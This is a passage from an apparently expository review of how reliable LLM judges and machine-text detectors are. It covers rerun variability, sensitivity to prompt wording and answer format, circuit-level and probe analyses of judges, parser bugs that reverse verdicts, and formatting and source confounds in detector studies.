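The overall wins and losses against the baseline never changed, but the order of the ten models sometimes did. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, more than half of all pairs of runs on Arena-Hard produced different sets of top three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro always produced the same top three, but on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, it reversed the order of two closely matched Llama models in four of the ten runs.

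Rerunning one judge does not show how much its ranking depends on the choice of judge. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings that one might expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. More reruns would not settle every close ranking either, because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models would remain statistically indistinguishable even if the judge were perfectly repeatable.

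Yagubyan studied a noisier condition, in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. Some of this disagreement may come from position bias, because the order of the answers also varied at random between runs. At a temperature of zero, with ten runs per question, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

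The instability was again uneven across questions. At the higher temperature, only 4% or 6% of verdicts on the median question, depending on the judge, differed from the most common verdict, but for each judge the figure exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest figure was 56%, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie, making three verdicts available.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority makes the verdict more reliable, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven runs. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

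Yagubyan also tested a second wording of the instructions on ten questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each wording. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those majorities might also have changed between two sets of 20 runs with the same wording. Yagubyan does not report that comparison, so the five changes are weak evidence that the wording affected the verdicts.

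### Small rewordings across 25 judges

JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, has 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. Each item comes with two instructions intended to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge answers each item twice with each instruction, and nothing else in the prompt changes.

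From these four answers, the researchers calculate how much agreement the judge loses when the wording changes, which equals the excess flip rate. The table gives the average for each task, excluding judges whose agreement on identical prompts was too low to interpret.

| Task | Items | What the judge returns | Judges included | Agreement lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | Score from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
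| Factual accuracy | 250 | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 20 | 4.5 |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 24 | 3.4 |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The researchers set two points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than that once the analysis accounted for similarities between models from the same company.

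Coherence stands out largely because its scale has five values, so a small shift is more likely to change the score. Most of the disagreements were by a single point. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That loss was still the largest of the four, but much closer to the others.

Larger models were not reliably more stable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model did not consistently lose less agreement than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

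The losses on the three tasks with two possible answers are of the same order as the effect of Yorke's coding description. The much larger excess in Yorke's label-only setup came from changing what the judge had to do before answering. The comparison is rough because the judges and tasks differ, but it suggests that small changes in wording usually matter less than changes to the judging procedure.

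The way a judge is connected can also hide its sensitivity to wording, as noise did in the JudgeSense pilot. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and through an agent harness, a program that sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature. On the coherence task, agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% with the direct connection to 56.0% with the harness, while agreement on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The gap between the two, which measures the loss from rewording, shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the verdicts had become less stable. A result measured through one connection may not hold when the judge is used through another.

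The benchmark includes no OpenAI models and only English text. Automated checks confirm that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and give them the same meaning, but nobody independently checked whether people would read the two instructions as the same question.

### How a test can manufacture flips

The check on what the answers mean corrects a mistake in the first version of JudgeSense. Most of its factuality instructions asked whether a text was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. A judge that considered a text accurate both times would correctly answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, but be scored as inconsistent.

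Eight of the nine judges in that version had almost exactly the same flip rate on factuality, about 37%. After Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for the opposite meanings, those eight had no flips, while the ninth, Mistral 7B, still had a flip rate of about 12%. The first version reported both sets of figures but used the uncorrected ones in its main results. The researchers have since withdrawn its data, partly because they had described handwritten items as coming from established benchmarks, so the percentages are useful only for illustrating the error. The near-identical rates suggested that the question was faulty, since different models are unlikely to share exactly the same weakness.

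The first version also hid instability by mistake, because its pairwise tasks always put the correct answer first, as Kirin's original test did. Eight of the nine judges chose "A" on every pair and so received a perfect stability score. The current version shows every pair in both orders.

Unreadable replies can also produce false flips. JudgeSense counts a reply as a disagreement when its program cannot extract a permitted answer. On the relevance task, 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable with one set of instructions and 12.2% with the other. Its apparent loss of 15.8 points could therefore come largely from the format of its replies, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence of sensitivity to wording. The judge also declined to answer about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which came from a medical collection. JudgeSense records these refusals separately because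 a refusal gives no verdict that could flip.

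## A rating and a yes-or-no label that disagree

A judge's verdict can also depend on the required answer format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. The model answered 3 when asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, but "No" when asked whether they were similar.

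A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the two answers don't directly contradict each other. But the sentences came from the high-similarity part of the test set, which people had rated at least 4, so the rating was a little low and the label was wrong. Counting such conflicts requires choosing the lowest rating that means "yes". The verdict reversed if that cutoff is 3, but not if it is 4.

### How often formats conflict

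In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had five language models judge the same texts on several scales. Ratings out of 5 and out of 10 matched each other fairly well, but yes-or-no answers matched ratings out of 10 poorly on all four criteria (harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness). The models were small or old (the best known is GPT-3.5-Turbo), so current judges may do better.

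Comparing two answers avoids the problem of choosing a cutoff. If a judge scores answer X above answer Y, it should also choose X when comparing them side by side. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B broke this rule on 23.32% of pairs. Their count includes pairs where the scores tied but the direct comparison had a winner, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues blame much of this conflict on coarse scores. Suppose a judge would give X a 4 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%, and Y a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. When they asked for scores on a finer scale and averaged them in this way, the conflict rate fell by about a third, to 14.89%, so coarse scores are probably not the whole explanation.

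A finer scale doesn't help much if the judge uses only a few of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring answers from 0 to 100 used only about 20 values and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed ties. Scores also tend to bunch near the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues found that two of their judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the answers that should have lost.

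The strongest judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its direct choices more often than other judges' scores matched theirs, but the agreement was still poor on their hard set. The choice of scale also affects accuracy. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

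### Tracing a judgment through the model

A model whose rating and label conflict might judge the text differently for each format, or it might form a single judgment and convert it badly into a number or a word. Feldhus and colleagues argue for a single judgment, and they looked for it inside five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models rated the grammar of a sentence, the logical consistency of two sentences, the similarity of two sentences, the sentiment of a review and the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer.

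They began with matched prompts that ask the same question about different content. In the similarity task, one prompt contains a pair of sentences whose similarity people rated 4 or higher, and the other contains a pair rated 2 or lower. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Every item also appears in a second format that asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Are these sentences semantically similar?", instead of requesting a rating.

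To measure a model's judgment on a rating prompt, the researchers used its expected rating,

expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives rating r. This number can move from 3.1 to 3.4 while the model's actual answer stays at 3.

Next, they traced which internal connections affect it. A language model consists of layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and small networks called MLPs, which process each position separately. Each component passes its output to later ones. The importance of a connection from a sender to a receiver is approximately

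(sender's activation on one prompt − its activation on the partner prompt) · (gradient of the expected rating at the receiver)

This estimates how much the expected rating would change if that one connection carried the partner prompt's signal. Testing every connection directly would take far too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task alone.

Because the formula is an approximation, the researchers checked it by running a model on one prompt and replacing the signals on the highest-ranked connections with those from the paired prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, replacing the signals on 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and sentiment, and worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B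 on logic and sentiment.

The researchers also traced the yes-or-no prompts. They call the connections that matter in both formats the "Latent Evaluator" and those that matter in only one the "Task Formatters". Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B on the grammar task, three mattered in both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

### Removing the shared part

This overlap does not prove that the shared part does the judging, because a component the model needs for everything would also appear in both traces. To see what the Qwen and Gemma models could still do without the shared part intact, Feldhus and colleagues gradually replaced the signals on its connections with signals from the opposite prompt. Judging accuracy usually held up at first and then collapsed, although on the logic task it often dropped after a single replacement.

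In a separate test, they switched off the shared components entirely and gave the models knowledge questions. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen components, repeating this three times. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the shared components, and to an average of 20% without the random ones. In four of the five models, switching off the shared components reduced accuracy less than switching off random ones on every knowledge test but one. In the fifth model, Gemma-3-12B, clinical accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the shared components and to 56% without random ones.

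The random control covers only the knowledge questions. Removing random components reduced Qwen2.5-7B to guessing on clinical questions, so it would probably have ruined the model's ratings too. The test suggests that the shared part is not a general bottleneck, but it doesn't show that judging depends on it more than on other components. For Gemma-3-27B, neither kind of removal lowered any score by more than six points, so the comparison provides little evidence about that model.

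### Moving a judgment from one format to the other

In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the activations of the shared components while a model gave a high rating. They then inserted those activations into the same model while it answered the yes-or-no version of the low-rated partner prompt, which it normally answered in the negative. If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on the logic task. The table shows how often this happened.

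| Model | Grammar | Logic | Similarity | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer

Inserting activations from the rating prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of "Yes" on the similarity task from 1.6% to 85.6%. The model converted the rating into a yes-or-no answer rather than simply copying the rating token, since it never answered "5".

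The transfer mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B. The 25.0% and 22.2% in the table are two pairs out of eight and two out of nine, and none of the 94 answers on sentiment changed.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output part, which they think blocks the transferred judgment in some models and tasks. On the logic task, for example, they found that Gemma-3-27B's late components spread probability fairly evenly across the three possible labels. But the number of labels can't fully explain the failures, because Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 99.1% of the time with the same three labels, while Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer 5.1% of the time on the similarity task, which has only two.

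The researchers acknowledge that the transfer would also fail if a model represented its judgment differently in each format. As evidence against this, they cite experiments in which they took the average difference in activations between high- and low-rated prompts on one task and added it to the activations on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the difference from the grammar task at double strength raised the average expected rating on the logic task from 3.32 to 4.98. In Gemma-3-12B, random changes of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs.

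These experiments moved a judgment between tasks, but both tasks used ratings. When the researchers added the difference from yes-or-no prompts to rating prompts, Gemma-3-27B's average similarity rating hardly moved, from 3.71 to 3.70, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 2.86 to 2.08. Inserting full activations instead worked no better, raising the rating to 4 or 5 on fewer than 7% of pairs in 22 of 24 combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute the failures to the output part, but separate representations would explain them equally well.

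The evidence for one shared judgment is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B, at least for transfer from ratings to labels. It is also good in Qwen2.5-14B on grammar and in Gemma-3-27B on similarity. The transfer test does not support a shared judgment in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-3-12B, the model in the lake example, the transfer worked on half of the similarity pairs and rarely on other tasks.

If the judgment is sound and only the conversion is faulty, reading the judgment directly should give better ratings. The researchers tried this by extracting a number from one attention head, using the model's own ratings and no human labels to find it. They tested it against human ratings of similarity, sentiment and helpfulness. The expected rating, which is the average of the five possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, correlated better with human ratings than the extracted number did in 13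 of the 15 combinations, and better than the model's most likely rating did in 14. The expected rating is also simpler to obtain when a judge provides probabilities, because it requires nothing else.

### Reading a preference from the activations

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied whether a judge that picks the wrong answer still has the information needed to pick the right one. They ran 50 open-weight judges on pairs of answers in both orders and recorded the judges' activations. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations which answer people had preferred. *Will the Judge Flip?* used a similar probe to predict which verdicts would change when the order of the answers was reversed.

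The table gives the average agreement with human labels on eight benchmarks. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's verdict | Both orders averaged | Probe | Gain over verdict (points) | Gain over averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 22 | 16 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 28 | 30 |
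| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 18 | 5 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 11 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 6 | 1 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 2 | −1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 6 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 1 | −2 |

The last column is the more useful comparison, because averaging both orders needs no human labels. In that column, the probe gains a lot on two benchmarks, a little on two others and almost nothing on the remaining four.

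The gains are largest where length predicts the human label. The adversarial part of LLMBar, for instance, pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better, and a probe could do well there by learning to pick the shorter answer. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used a probe with access to more of the activations, and it was right on 84.6% of the LLMBar pairs. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it was still right on 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. It therefore kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing.

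The probe needs labelled data, and the labels must come from the kind of material it will judge. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse than the judges' own verdicts. Applying a probe to a new judge on the same benchmark worked better, gaining 8 points on LLMBar but losing 1 on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2. Anyone with labels could also use them to fine-tune the judge. With 256 labels, average accuracy across four judges and three benchmarks was 55.0% for the raw verdict, 63.4% for the probe and 72.4% after a light form of fine-tuning.

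The probe gained nothing when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected this, because a single answer cannot win by being longer than its rival or by coming first. But on these two collections of texts in Indian languages, neither the judges' scores (−0.006 and 0.013) nor the probe's predictions (0.017 and −0.053) had much correlation with human scores. The judges may have lacked the relevant information, so the result is weak evidence about rating tasks where they do better.

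A successful probe also doesn't show that the judge used the information the probe finds, because activations can contain clues to the better answer that didn't affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim otherwise.

### When the parser reverses the verdict

A verdict can also change after the model has given it. Most judges return text, and a separate program called a parser turns it into a label. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) describes a parser that recorded every negative verdict as positive.

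The study examined how often small language models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser first checked whether the judge's reply contained the string "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains that string, the parser read INCORRECT verdicts as CORRECT.

The mistake showed up in the totals, which were 190 correct, 0 incorrect, 10 retracted and 0 unclear. By that count, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected. Aamir and Bin Adil knew this could not be true because they had already read transcripts containing wrong answers. They changed the parser to match whole words and check for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the model's answers, so they only had to rerun the grading, which takes minutes.

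Repeating the judgments would not have exposed this fault, because the parser made the same mistake every time.

String searches cause similar trouble when a program grades answers without a judge. If the correct answer is Mars and a model gives in with "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", a search for "Mars" marks the reply as correct. Replacing the search with the LLM judge changed 134 of 772 labels for one model and 170 of 792 for the other, and raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

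Schema-enforced output puts the verdict in its own field, so the parser doesn't have to search the reply for it. The tester gives the model's provider a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each field allows, and the software restricts the model's output to text that fits the schema. Ayyagari required an explanation followed by a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie", using a response schema for the Gemini judge and a forced tool call, which works like filling in a form, for the Claude judges. For one judge in Ayyagari's pilot, this cut unreadable replies from about 24% to almost none.

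Even with a schema, a long explanation can reach the maximum length before the model gets to the verdict, so Ayyagari stopped the experiment if more than 1% of the replies in a run were unreadable. Requiring a particular format can also change how a model reasons, so a tester who adopts a schema halfway through a comparison may introduce flips. Putting the explanation before the verdict at least lets the judge reason before it answers.

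A schema also doesn't stop a program from attaching the wrong meaning to a valid verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend trusting no labels until the totals have been checked for impossible values, such as a count of zero for an outcome that certainly occurred or an accuracy far beyond the model's ability. This check would miss a program that swapped A and B in a set where each wins about half the time, because the totals would look normal. A few test pairs with an obvious winner would reveal the swap.

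## A machine-text detector and the removal of bold type

The script that prepares a text for an evaluator can reverse the verdict, as can the parser that processes the evaluator's output. In Kirichenko's study of Russian machine-text detection, removing the bold type from one document changed a classifier's verdict from "machine" to "human", although the words stayed the same.

The study covers 1,882 Russian documents. People wrote 803 of them, all published before 2022. These are news, free-form prose, academic papers, translations and template-based articles for search engines. Four language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Nvidia, wrote the other 1,079. Each model did the same 45 writing tasks twice under each of three briefs. The neutral brief only described the task, the strict brief set firm editorial rules, and the avoidance brief included an instruction to leave out typical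 features of machine writing.

Kirichenko used four measures of how machine-like each document was. A style index combines countable features of the text into a score from 0 to 100, using weights that Kirichenko fixed before collecting the data. A trained classifier uses the same kind of features but learns its weights from the corpus, and it labels a text "machine" if the probability reaches 0.5. The third measure uses an open Russian language model to calculate how predictable the text is, and more predictable text counts as more machine-like. The fourth is an LLM judge that rates the text from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and its score is the median of three runs.

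The classifier is a set of 18 models, each trained on the corpus with a different group of documents left out, such as one genre or one company's texts. A document's verdicts come only from the models that did not train on it.

### What removing the bold type changed

Before scoring, a script makes two versions of each document. The full version keeps all the text but drops the formatting marks. The prose version also leaves out headings, lists and tables. The script also counts certain kinds of formatting, including fragments in bold, and the classifier receives these counts along with features of the text.

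The document came from Nvidia's Nemotron model under the neutral brief. The script had treated some of the bold lines as headings, including one that translates roughly as "How to turn SEO reports into money:". Without the bold markers, it treated them as ordinary prose.

| | With bold markers | Without bold markers |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 14,485 characters | The same 14,485 characters |
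| Prose version | 5,540 characters | 5,792 characters |
| Bold fragments counted | 76 | 0 |
| Probability of "machine", six models | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.23 |

All six models that could score this document reversed their verdicts. Kirichenko changed the prose version and the bold count together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

The original probabilities were also almost as far above the threshold as they could be, so a user who trusted only confident verdicts would have trusted these. In the margin model's terms, the shift exceeded even this wide margin.

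Kirichenko found the case while reviewing 30 of the least stable results. A program compared the texts before and after each edit, with the name of the edit and the classifier's probabilities hidden. It found no difference in this document because it compared only the full versions. Anyone else who inspected the cleaned text would also have concluded that the classifier had received the same input twice.

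Kirichenko therefore argues that preprocessing is part of the measuring instrument, and that developers should publish its version and keep it fixed, as they do with a model's weights. Otherwise the verdict on an author's text could change because a website adopted a new template or a developer updated the script that detects headings.

### How often formatting flipped the verdict

This document is an extreme case. Kirichenko applied ten kinds of edit to 60 documents and, for each kind, calculated the average share of models whose verdict on a document changed. The table shows the six edits with the highest averages. Its last two columns give the share of documents whose style index or LLM judge score moved by more than five points.

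| Edit | Documents with changed classifier input | Classifier flip rate | Index moved over 5 points | Judge moved over 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthening by repeating sentences | 100% | 45.1% | 57% | 23% |
| Reordering paragraphs | 75% | 5.5% | 27% | 13% |
| Changing markup, such as bold | 47% | 2.3% | 7% | 3% |
| Correcting punctuation | 98% | 1.7% | 10% | 5% |
| Shortening | 100% | 1.5% | 57% | 12% |
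| Removing headings | 40% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The other four edits, which included adding spelling errors, had flip rates of 0.1% or less.

The classifier gives the same probability every time it scores the same input, so its repeat baseline is zero and its flip rate equals its excess flip rate. The judge's column is harder to interpret because three runs of the judge on a single text already differed by an average of 4.78 points.

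The 2.3% flip rate for removing markup also depends heavily on the Nemotron document. Over 60 documents, an average of 2.3% equals about 1.4 fully flipped documents, and the Nemotron document accounts for one of them. The edit did not change the classifier's input for 32 of the 60 documents, often because they had no markup to remove or because the script already ignored it. Among the remaining 28, the average flip rate was about 5%.

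Removing bold type is therefore unlikely to change the verdict on a typical document from this corpus. But the author of an exceptional document can still see the verdict change, and no one could have identified that document from the original probabilities.

### Why repeated sentences looked human

Repeating sentences had a much larger effect. Kirichenko's program duplicated every fourth sentence and placed the copy next to the original, making each document about 25% longer. This flipped 109 of the 464 verdicts (23.5%), all from "machine" to "human", counting each combination of document and model once. The average in the table is higher, at 45.1%, because the flips were concentrated in documents that only a few models could score.

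Kirichenko first attributed the flips to the change in length but later withdrew that explanation. Shortening the documents by 24% flipped only four of the 464 verdicts. The loss of paragraph breaks could not explain the difference either, because shortening removed more breaks.

The explanation that fits is a feature that measures how much the similarity between neighbouring sentences varies. The program represents each sentence as a list of numbers and compares each list with the next. Two identical sentences have a similarity of 1.0, while ordinary neighbours in these documents score around 0.5. Duplicating every fourth sentence makes one neighbouring pair in five identical. If the other pairs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard deviation over all pairs rises to about 0.21.

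In the training data, this variation was usually higher in human writing, with a median of 0.091 against 0.075 for machine writing, and all 18 models had learned to associate higher variation with human authors. The duplicated sentences raised the variation in all 60 documents, by a median of 7.86 times its usual spread across the corpus. The classifier was applying a pattern from its training data to texts far outside the range where that pattern had held.

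Kirichenko suggests that the models learned the pattern from errors in collecting the human texts. Web scraping had copied some passages twice, and even after corrections, 17 human documents contained many repeated sentences, while no machine documents did. These errors probably explain only a small part of the pattern. According to the effect size Kirichenko reports, the variation was higher in the human text in about 89% of possible human-machine pairs, and 17 documents out of 803 are too few to produce such a broad difference. Human writers may vary more from one sentence to the next.

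The explanation also applies only to the classifier. Kirichenko does not know why the repeated sentences affected the likelihood measure and the judge.

### An effect whose sign depends on the measure

The study's main question was whether the brief changes how machine-like a model's text appears. Kirichenko compared pairs of texts that the same model wrote for the same task under different briefs. Because a model wrote both texts in each pair, human authorship cannot explain any difference between them. The table shows the average change when the avoidance brief replaced the neutral one.

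| Measure | Change | 95% interval | Texts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style index | −1.77 | −2.66 to −0.88 | Less machine-like |
| Trained classifier | −0.094 | −0.147 to −0.046 | Less machine-like |
| Unpredictability to a language model | +0.114 | 0.096 to 0.131 | Less machine-like |
| LLM judge | +0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 | More machine-like |
| Style index without structural features | +2.03 | 0.90 to 3.14 | More machine-like |
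| Classifier without structural features | +0.017 | −0.013 to 0.050 | No clear change |

The number in the third row is positive but indicates a change in the same direction as the first two, because less predictable text counts as less machine-like. The sizes of the changes can't be compared across measures because each measure uses its own scale.

The fifth row shows that the style index can disagree with itself. Its structural features describe formatting, such as how often bold type appears and how much of the document lies outside ordinary prose. On these features alone, the avoidance brief lowered the score by 19.78 points. On the other features, it raised the score by 2.03. The reported figures imply that the structural features carry about 17.4% of the total weight, so the change in the full index is

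0.826 × 2.03 − 0.174 × 19.78 ≈ −1.77

The sign of the effect therefore depends on how much weight formatting receives. With the same texts and features, any structural weight below about 9.3% would have produced a positive effect. The avoidance brief worked if heavy formatting counts as part of what makes writing machine-like, but it backfired slightly if only the wording counts.

The strict brief produced the opposite pattern. It raised the full index by 3.28 points (interval 2.02 to 4.61) but lowered the index without structural features by 1.69 points (interval −3.29 to −0.03). The decrease was not statistically significant after Kirichenko's correction for multiple comparisons.

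The same breakdown isn't possible for the classifier, because leaving out the structural features meant training a new model. But the negative effect disappeared without those features, which suggests that formatting was important there too. The classifier's comparison also covers only the 15 search-engine tasks, while the other measures cover all 45.

The judge is less isolated than the count of three measures against one suggests. The index and the classifier use the same features, so Kirichenko treats their agreement as one piece of evidence. The judge received only the prose version, without headings, lists or tables, and when the index leaves out structural features, it agrees with the judge. But the likelihood measure also used the prose version and gave the opposite result, so differences in the input cannot explain the whole disagreement.

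### Whether the judge's result is reliable

One possible objection is that the judge's scores are too crude to show an effect of half a point. Its median scores took only 15 different values across 1,882 documents, and 85.9% of the documents received one of two scores. The three runs on each text also agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.477, so a little under half of the variation in single-run scores reflected consistent differences between texts, and the rest came from differences between runs.

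Some of this noise averages out. By the standard formula, the mean of three runs, each with a reliability of 0.477, has a reliability of 3 × 0.477 / (1 + 2 × 0.477), or about 0.73, and the median should behave similarly. Kirichenko also averaged over 359 pairs of texts. Random noise makes an average less precise but does not bias it, and the interval for the judge's effect excludes zero.

The 0.52-point rise is still tiny, equivalent to a five-point increase in 37 of the 359 pairs and no change in the rest. The judge's average also rose by almost the same amount, 0.51 points, under the strict brief, which asked for something quite different. The rise may therefore come from something both briefs share, such as longer instructions that lead to more careful writing, rather than from the request to avoid machine-like features.

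The reversal within the style index is therefore better evidence than the judge's disagreement. It uses the same texts, and the arithmetic shows exactly what changes the sign.

Kirichenko specified only the index in full before seeing any results. The other three measures were planned in detail after the index result but before they were run, so they count as exploratory. Kirichenko discloses having developed the index and does not treat it as the standard that the other measures should match.

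### When the source gives away the answer

The classifier scored almost perfectly on AUROC, the usual measure, with a median of 0.997 for ranking machine texts above human ones. But Kirichenko also trained a model that received only the name of the source, and its median AUROC was 1.000.

The human documents came from websites and archives, and the machine documents came directly from the four language models, so no source supplied both kinds of text. Anything that distinguishes those sources, such as a website's page layout or an error in extracting its text, also distinguishes human from machine writing in this corpus. Because of this confounding, a classifier can score well by recognising the sources while learning little about authorship.

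The model given only the source ranked the documents perfectly, but at the threshold of 0.5 its median false positive rate was 100%, meaning that it labeled every human document "machine". Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to every human document from an unfamiliar website and 0.99 to every document from a familiar language model. Every machine document then scores higher than every human one, but all the scores are above 0.5.

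The main classifier, which used 22 style features, did much better, with a median false positive rate of 3.8%. But the rate depended on which documents were left out of training. When Kirichenko left out the search-engine articles, the classifier wrongly labelled 31% of the human-written test documents as machine-written, including 52% of the academic papers. The false positive rate in this test had been 23 percentage points lower, on the same texts, before Kirichenko corrected a fault in how the training process chose one setting.

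A school or publisher usually has to judge texts that all arrive through the same channel. The classifier cannot use differences between sources there, so its high AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would perform. Kirichenko concludes that a "machine" verdict from such a system cannot serve as grounds for an accusation.

Confounding is less of a problem for the comparison between briefs, since the same model wrote both texts in each pair. It still affects the classifier's row in that comparison, because the classifier learned its weights from the confounded data.

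The study covers one corpus in one language and includes no human writing from after 2021. It cannot show how often detectors elsewhere have these faults, but research on English texts has found similar faults.

### Line breaks in English abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten English collections of scientific writing that researchers use to train and test detectors. In three of them, the human texts are abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. These abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, and their lines were typically 76 characters long in the collections where the researchers measured them. The machine-written abstracts were long blocks of text. In one collection, checking for a double space identified the human abstracts with 99% accuracy.

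A collection can contain such a clue without a detector relying on it. To test for reliance, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing, quotation marks and dashes typical of the human ones. A program checked that every letter and digit stayed the same. They also made a placebo version, which went through the same process but received formatting typical of machine texts. Their measure is

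net reversals = share reversed by human-style formatting − share reversed by the placebo

where both shares refer to machine texts that the detector had originally labelled correctly. The placebo has a similar purpose to the repeat baseline, but it also removes the effect of reformatting a text in general.

For one public detector, a RoBERTa model trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing, net reversals ranged from 42% to 58% on the three arXiv collections. That detector had caught only 32% to 44% of the machine abstracts, so these are large shares of a fairly small group. A second detector, originally built for GPT-2, had net reversals of 23% to 35%. A third, RADAR, had 5% to 18%, but its average score hardly moved.

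In another collection, the formatting difference was reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. If the first detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, machine-style formatting should cause more reversals here than human-style formatting. It did, reversing 41.8% of the correct verdicts, compared with 7.9% for human-style formatting.

The fault mostly caused detectors to miss machine texts. Giving human texts machine-style formatting reversed at most 2% of the correct verdicts for any of the three detectors.

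A detector can use line breaks only if its tokenizer, the component that divides text into units for the model, keeps them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps line breaks, and DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, on the same arXiv collections. On new texts from the same collection, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 out of 1, while DeBERTa scored between 0.69 and 0.77. RoBERTa lost this advantage on four collections where formatting did not separate the classes, and scored 0.333, the score a model gets by giving every text the same label.

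### Removing the formatting first

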